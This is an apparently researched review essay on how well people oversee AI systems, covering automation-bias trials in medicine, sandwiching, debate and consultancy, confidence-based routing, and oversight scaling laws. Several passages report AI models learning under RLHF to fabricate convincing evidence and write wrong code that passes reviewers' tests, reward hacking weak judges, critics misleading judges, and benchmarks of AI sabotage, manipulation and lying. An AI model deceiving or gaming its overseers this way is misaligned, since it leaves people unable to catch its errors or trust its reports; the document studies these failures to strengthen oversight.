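*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult conventional medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half of them received sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

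Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

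These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the flawed group had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The gap was probably larger among participants who looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

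One can reasonably object to calling this automation bias, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI. The gap between the groups would look the same if the physicians would have scored 74% on their own, with good advice adding about 11 points and bad advice doing almost no harm. A lower score alone doesn't establish bias either, because the physicians may have lacked the knowledge to see that the advice was wrong.

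*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. It also reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify. If so, reviewers will trust AI most on the tasks where Relins and Birks' argument is strongest.

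A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes from those who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, which the researchers took as strong evidence that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the physicians, so the result doesn't show how physicians would respond to a wrong assessment.

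*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) tested a remedy for automation bias. The 72 physicians in the study were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light showed the average rating from three other language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

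The researchers call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also gives physicians new information. It is a consistency test that other models carry out, and it takes the physician almost no time. The trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from the benchmark figure's. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect because people had put them there. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

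### When models learn what reviewers approve of

Reviewers' approval can also shape the models themselves, as users' approval did in OpenAI's sycophantic update. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second program learns to predict people's ratings and provides the reward signal. If the raters miss certain errors, training can favour answers that contain those errors.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Reviewers judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program. The passages were about 3,700 words long and would take roughly fifteen minutes to read, so reviewers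 couldn't redo the work.

After the model was trained, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell from 70% to 52% for programs. For questions about passages, it fell from 59% to 35% with one version of the training and from 53% to 30% with another. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

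The training made the model's errors harder to catch with the checks reviewers had time for. Before it, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented evidence unrelated to the question. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included statistics, was more convincing. Its wrong programs had usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training they could pass all of the reviewer's tests. In one case the later program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program. It was also harder to read, so the reviewer had little besides the tests to go on.

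*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on what caused this. They examined the code and report serious faults in the training. It cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the program that scored the answers was never given the passages. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by making its answers sound correct.

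Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the scoring program. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or rerun the other two experiments. For programming, they found that the training had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

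*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that withholding the passages imitates real reviewers, who don't have time to check long documents. That is true of many reviewers, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and didn't mention the shortened texts or the withheld passages. The paper is now weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading. Its measurements of the reviewers are less affected, because people did accept more wrong answers when those answers were better argued, regardless of what had improved the arguments.

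Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible and note that models in public use have learned to mislead people when companies trained them on users' reactions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models trained to persuade. Instructions and examples of honest persuasion gave only fragile protection against tactics such as fabrication when training rewarded only successful persuasion. The researchers also tested direct penalties for such tactics and better detection of fabricated claims.

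Arguments for true answers persuade people more often than arguments for false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants tried to talk people into an answer. When participants received no feedback, the assistants succeeded 81% of the time if the answer was true and 48% if it was false. An argument therefore gives people some information about the truth, but a reviewer who accepts nearly half of false claims needs another way to check them. Feedback helped a great deal when the AI offered short hints instead of a conversation. Participants who learned whether their answers were right cut their reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%, while their reliance on helpful hints fell only from 32% to 28%. Participants without feedback showed no such improvement.

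## What have sandwiching experiments shown?

A reviewer who can't do a piece of work herself might still supervise it well with a good method, such as cross-examining the model or hearing the case against its answer. To test such a method, researchers need to know whether she reached the right answer, so they need tasks that are too hard for her but that other people can do. Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it sandwiching.

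### The design

The researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. For example, a model might write short programs better than people who can't code but worse than software engineers. The non-coders try to get the model to write programs as good as the engineers' own, and the engineers grade the result.

In a sandwiching experiment, the model must be better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. If the non-experts were better than the model, they could check its work by redoing it, and the experiment wouldn't test how people supervise a more capable system. The experts must be better than the model so that they can grade the result reliably.

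The non-experts may question the model, retrain it, divide the task among themselves or use other AI systems, but they may not get any help from the experts. Bowman and colleagues describe this rule as covering anything the experts have already written, so people trying to get good medical advice from a model could not consult a medical textbook. Replying to a comment on the post, Cotra agreed that the model should not be trained on data from the experts either. The rule is strict because the non-experts stand in for people in a future where models know more than every expert.

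The non-experts keep adjusting their method until they are convinced that the model is performing well, and the experts grade it only after that. In real use, people would have to decide without a grade when to start relying on the model, so the experiment tests that decision too.

Sandwiching cannot test supervision of a model that is better than all experts, which is the situation it is meant to prepare for. Cotra argued that a method that worked in several fields, and for people of several levels of ability, would probably keep working as a model went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. No sandwiching experiment can confirm that extrapolation. Researchers could grade some tasks with hindsight, for example by checking a model's stock picks a year later. Sandwiching also becomes possible on fewer tasks as models improve. In the FindTheFlaws tests, the best model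 already named at least as many errors as the human experts on five of the six kinds of material.

The design is also weak against a model that deliberately misleads people, because the model might behave well while researchers grade it and cause harm later. Cotra accepted this but expected milder versions of such behaviour to appear first and give researchers something to study.

One commenter on the post pointed out that people have faced the same problem for centuries. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, she doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The commenter thought there was still no good solution, and that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a much better contract.

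### People with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on Cotra's proposal. They tested the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the model however they liked. To make the experiment easier to run, they did not let participants retrain the model, and they used existing answer keys instead of live experts.

One group answered questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from school to professional level. Another answered QuALITY questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The second group had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text. Every question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

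| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model scored about 10 points above the model's best score and closed more than half of the gap between people working alone and experts.

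The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, who had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories without help. This was reasonable, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Unlike real reviewers, participants learned the right answer after every question. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

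Access to the model also made people more confident, and sometimes too confident. Even when the combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants said they trusted the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They reported asking for definitions before an answer, and some checked whether the model contradicted itself by posing each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. If these strategies explained the results, they would be encouraging evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

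### Did people supervise the model or defer to it?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

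Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In this way, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone, even if the person never spots an error.

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose people knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the others. Their score of 57.2% alone then means that k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 43%. If they left the other 57% to the model, and it got 57.2% of those right, the pair would score:

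0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation generously assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does as well on questions that puzzle people as on others.

The results are no longer good evidence that cross-examination worked, though the transcripts do not prove that people deferred. People may have asked more about harder questions, which would link long conversations to wrong answers even if asking helped.

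On the story questions, by contrast, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who had not read the story could not answer from their own knowledge. The same calculation predicts a score of 72% for the stories, and the actual score was 77%. Participants may have gained the extra five points by checking quotations against the text, which takes no expertise, or by asking the model better questions than the researchers' single direct one.

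Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest becomes less useful as models improve. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and the model is right on a share m, the pair scores k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) more than the model alone. With k at 43% and m at 57%, the gain is 18 points. Once the model is right 95% of the time, the gain is about 2 points, and probably less in practice because a better model will also know more of what people know. People are also sometimes wrong about what they know. If they are right on 90% of the questions they feel sure about and the model is right on 95% of the same questions, they lower the score by answering those questions themselves. Reviewers who follow this strategy also never catch the model's errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

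### Can people do better than copying the answer?

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants would rarely be able to answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It was right 75% of the time, so anyone could score 75% by copying it.

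In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half went straight to the chat and scored 69% afterwards, significantly worse than the model alone. The other half first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73% after the chat, not significantly different from the model alone.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, gives enough detail to estimate how well people reviewed the model's answers. The model's direct answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in total. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, a detection rate of 37.5%. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies in only 40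 of the 72.

Participants corrected 72 of the model's errors, but since overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have rejected its answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right, a false override rate of about 18%.

Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this analysis, so somebody should repeat it, but an argument for the other answer takes almost no effort to produce.

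The second experiment gave people web access and much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, such as what exactly a Lojban word means.

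Participants who had only the answer scored 74%, and those who also had the research questions scored 73%. The participants spent a total of roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Weak financial incentives do not seem to explain this, because the last 39 participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer and scored about the same.

The research questions may have been poor. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. A model that has overlooked something may also fail to suggest looking for it.

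After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. One participant who found no evidence against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims.

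A reader can reasonably become more confident in an answer after a search fails to contradict it. Suppose she is 75% sure of an answer, and a search would turn up a contradiction 30% of the time if the answer were wrong and 5% of the time if it were right. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds no contradiction and drop to 33% if she finds one. Across the wrong answers, her average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%, but in the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose.

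Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73% too, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may pull people's scores towards the model's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. This is only a possibility worth testing, because there were just ten people and they were not part of the randomised groups.

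All of these participants were lay people, and the two aids were simple. Recchia and colleagues stress that one can conclude little from their results about more elaborate methods, such as debates with several turns, which they did not test.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that assumption holds, the judge can learn the truth from debaters whose claims she could not check herself.

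Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to argue for, as a chatbot does in ordinary use.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found the first clear benefit from debate on a realistic task. The experts in their main experiment were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. They argued over questions about QuALITY stories that the judge had not read, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

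Michael and colleagues examined the judges' mistakes and concluded that debate should improve as experts become more skilled. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would have found. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it better.

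The result did not hold when GPT-4 took the experts' place. Judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when human consultants did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

The judges' confidence was also a problem. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate, −1.24 for human consultancy and about −1.2 for both AI versions, so judges beat that baseline on average only in human debate.

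In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran similar experiments with language models as the experts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts Khan and colleagues' study and Michael and colleagues' study among those in which judges did worse with consultancy than with debate.

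### What should debate have to beat?

These comparisons depend heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges lost accuracy by agreeing with stronger consultants because the researchers had assigned every consultant the wrong answer half the time. If the consultants had chosen their own answers, the stronger ones would presumably have been right more often, and agreeing with them would have been sensible.

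The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much this matters. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer left judges right 60% of the time. Since the overall figure was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. Now suppose the consultant chose its own answer and was right 90% of the time. If the judges behaved as before, their accuracy would be:

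0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.85

This is about the same as the 84% they achieved with debate, and copying the consultant would have scored 90%.

If a judge picks the right side 84% of the time, whether the model's preferred answer is right or wrong, debate catches 84% of the model's errors but overturns 16% of its correct answers. Debate then reduces errors only when the model is wrong more than 16% of the time.

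Michael and colleagues made the consultant wrong so often to simulate a worst case for training by human approval, which may teach a model to argue convincingly for false answers. If a model is lying about something important, its good record on ordinary questions does not help the judge. A judge who always accepts the model's answer will catch none of its lies, while one with an 84% detection rate would catch most of them. Consultancy with assigned answers is therefore a sensible comparison for people worried about deliberate deception, but open consultancy is better for an organisation whose model is usually right and makes honest mistakes.

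Even on the same questions, the best oversight method can depend on whether the model is defending a correct or an incorrect answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and let a stronger model choose which answer to defend. According to Recchia and colleagues, adding an opponent made the judges more accurate when the stronger model had chosen wrongly and less accurate when it had chosen correctly, with no consistent gain overall.

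Researchers have proposed other comparisons. Roger (2024) suggested training the open consultant to be as persuasive as possible, which would make it harder to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has the model argue for each answer in separate runs and compares the scores it earns, because a good method should reward the model more for arguing for the correct answer.

These experiments also differ from ordinary review, where the reviewer has usually seen the model's answer already. Michael and colleagues' judges almost always started out undecided, and nobody told them which answer an AI system preferred. Recchia and colleagues recommend showing judges that answer before the debate begins, to test whether debate still works when they are already inclined to believe it.

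### Human judges since 2025

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on judges who already had strong mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims about it, and both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, consultancy also raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

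Carro and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experiments involved 507 people. In the main experiments, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject.

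Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant improvement, but barely changed after consultancy with assigned answers, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, respectively. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final accuracy was also not clearly better than guessing.

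Combining several judges' votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other added almost nothing.

A reviewer willing to trust an AI system would have done better still by copying its answers, making far fewer errors on these questions. The researchers also tested five commercial models as judges, all weaker than the model doing the debating. These models chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Carro and colleagues do not compare these scores with the human judges', because they were studying whether debate can correct people's false beliefs. Debate may be a good way to change the mind of someone who distrusts AI and so won't copy its answers.

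Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Carro and colleagues' experiment is not such a test, because its consultants argued for assigned answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with judging an answer on its own, but mainly as a way of producing training signals for models. It cites Engels and colleagues, who studied four oversight games and found that debate did best when the gap in capability between overseer and system was fixed. They also found that, with every method they tried, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw became stronger.

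## Does an oversight method that works in one domain work in the next?

A hospital that uses a general-purpose model for 40 types of task would need thousands of planted errors to test its reviewers on each one. It could avoid most of that work if a method that helped reviewers check discharge letters also helped them check doses and everything else. The question of transfer is whether an oversight method that worked in one domain, or on one system, works in another.

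Two linked studies come closest to a direct test. Both combined human and AI judgements, and Rishub Jain helped lead both, so they share much of their design. The first covered a single task, and the second drew questions from nine sources.

### Routing in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a way to make people and AI more accurate together than either is alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed had mostly left every final decision to a person and, on average, failed to achieve this. Jain and colleagues instead used confidence-based routing, which gives people only the cases the AI is unsure about.

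An AI fact-checker and crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common judgement became its verdict, and the share of attempts that reached that verdict became its confidence. About five crowd workers checked each sentence without seeing the AI's work, and the researchers took their majority vote.

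The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain from routing depends on the share of cases that go to people, r, and on how accurate people (h) and the AI (a) are on those cases:

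gain = r(h − a)

Here r is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and the gain is 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605), or 1.6 percentage points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured it. But a range of other thresholds also produced a gain.

Of the nine ways tested to help people with the difficult sentences, the best was to show them the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its conclusions. This raised individual workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The evidence helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%).

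Workers who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence relied on the AI too much. They did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing only the verdict did no significant harm. Showing workers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The workers may have ignored the arguments, which were very long.

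Routing combined with evidence reached 91.3% overall. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing still helped in that later round, but evidence, which had been the best form of assistance, no longer made a significant difference, even though the task and the pool of workers were the same. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

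### Routing on other kinds of question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried related methods on 1,886 questions. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 400 crowd workers. They left one source out of the routing experiment because the model already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. For the other eight, routing worked like this:

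1. GPT-5-mini answers each question 20 times and states its confidence each time. Its most common answer counts as its answer, and the average confidence of the responses that gave this answer counts as its confidence.
2. The researchers compare these figures with the actual results on 40% of the questions and adjust them. If the model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, they treat 90% as 70%.
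3. On the same 40%, they look for the confidence threshold that would have given the highest accuracy. They do this separately for each source, except that the three sources about deception share a threshold.
4. On the remaining 952 questions, they use the model's answer when its confidence is above the threshold and the workers' majority answer when it is below.

The table shows the results for a version that also required the workers to be confident before their answer replaced the model's.

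| Questions | People | AI | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up online (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Spotting manipulation by an AI tutor (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
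| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Spotting lies by an AI assistant (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, or four questions out of 952. Three were from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

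FACTS Search is the source most like the original task, and the results are similar. The AI alone was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% in Jain and colleagues' study, and routing gained 1.6 points in both. Three questions are too few to prove that the method transferred, but we would expect this pattern if it worked on a similar task and not on the others.

### Why routing failed

People could correct few of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong and the workers' majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing between them would have improved on the AI's accuracy by only about nine percentage points.

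The workers also struggled with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Xu and colleagues identified 122 of these in the test set, or 13% of its questions, close to the 15% that Jain and colleagues had sent to people. In fact-checking, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on such cases. Here they were 2.5 points less accurate (35.2% compared with 37.7%), so handing over all 122 would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. FACTS Search was again the exception. On the 20 FACTS Search questions where the AI was least confident, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%, a difference of three questions.

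On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an area under the curve (the measure used in the sepsis studies) of about 0.5. Adjusting the confidence figures could not help because they contained no useful information.

This missed the study's best opportunity, which was in SHADE-Arena. Participants there judged whether an AI agent's behaviour was suspicious, and their majority answer differed from the AI rater's on about 60% of the transcripts. Because there were only two possible answers, one side had to be right whenever they disagreed. The accuracy figures therefore imply that perfect routing, which always picks the correct side, would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the AI rater alone.

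Xu and colleagues noticed patterns that a better router might use. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social tricks, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. In FACTS Search, people did better on questions that needed a single fact, and the AI did better when it had to combine several.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested this idea by turning the patterns into written rules, which a language model used to route a new set of AI safety questions. The rules captured almost none of the possible gain, leaving accuracy about 15 points below perfect routing. The researchers suggest that the areas where people can add something may be highly specific to each domain.

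### Two kinds of help

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance made people more accurate on the questions where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Majority votes, which are usually more accurate than individual answers, improved much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

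About two-thirds of the extra correct answers were on questions the AI had answered correctly. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points on questions the AI got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This kind of assistance mostly brings people's answers closer to the AI's, so it does little to help them catch its errors.

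For another group, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered the ones it was less than 80% confident about, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one. On FACTS Search this raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, because many of the questions could be broken into separate facts for people to look up. On the long stories accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but that improvement came from the AI, which also scored 62.5% alone. People had answered almost none of the smaller questions about the stories.

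The method got all 17 questions on deception wrong, while unaided people got nine right. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The method's AI split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On GPQA Diamond, the number of correct answers fell from six out of 12 to one, partly because the questions required several kinds of expert knowledge at once. The FACTS Search results alone would have given a manager no warning of either failure.

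These numbers are small, and the study has other limits. The participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected many more of the AI's mistakes in science. The participants could also use other AI tools to look things up, so the "unaided" group may have had some AI help. The researchers tested only one AI model, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer errors for people to correct. The researchers also accidentally listed the correct answer first in every GPQA Diamond question.

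### Debate on different tasks

The early evidence for debate came mostly from questions about stories that the judge could not read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, science, logic and questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were language models, most of them weaker.

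Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for. Whether debate also beat having the judge answer alone depended on the task. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. Even on the text questions, judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

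Debate may therefore have worked on the stories largely because the debaters showed the judge relevant quotations. A lawyer with access to the whole contract already has the relevant passages, so the story experiments provide little evidence about whether debate would help her interpret them.

Debate can still help when the judge sees everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of language models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with open consultancy, this improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the pairs that did not benefit, the judge did its own checking in at least two-thirds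 of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in less than a third with one. In all three programming pairs, the judge faced the same kind of problem, so a method can also fail to transfer between models on a single task.

AI judges can't reliably stand in for people either. The debates that improved human judgement in Carro and colleagues' experiments had mixed effects on language models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

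Researchers hope to use debate to train models, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic was added, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers had to limit how much the critic wrote, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing more. They also describe a similar mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. Researchers have not yet shown that debate training works consistently, even within mathematics.

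### Oversight and the capability gap

A method may also stop working when the model under review improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to predict this. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and give each player a rating like those used in chess. If the model's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, then:

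chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If the model is 400 points ahead, it is about 9%.

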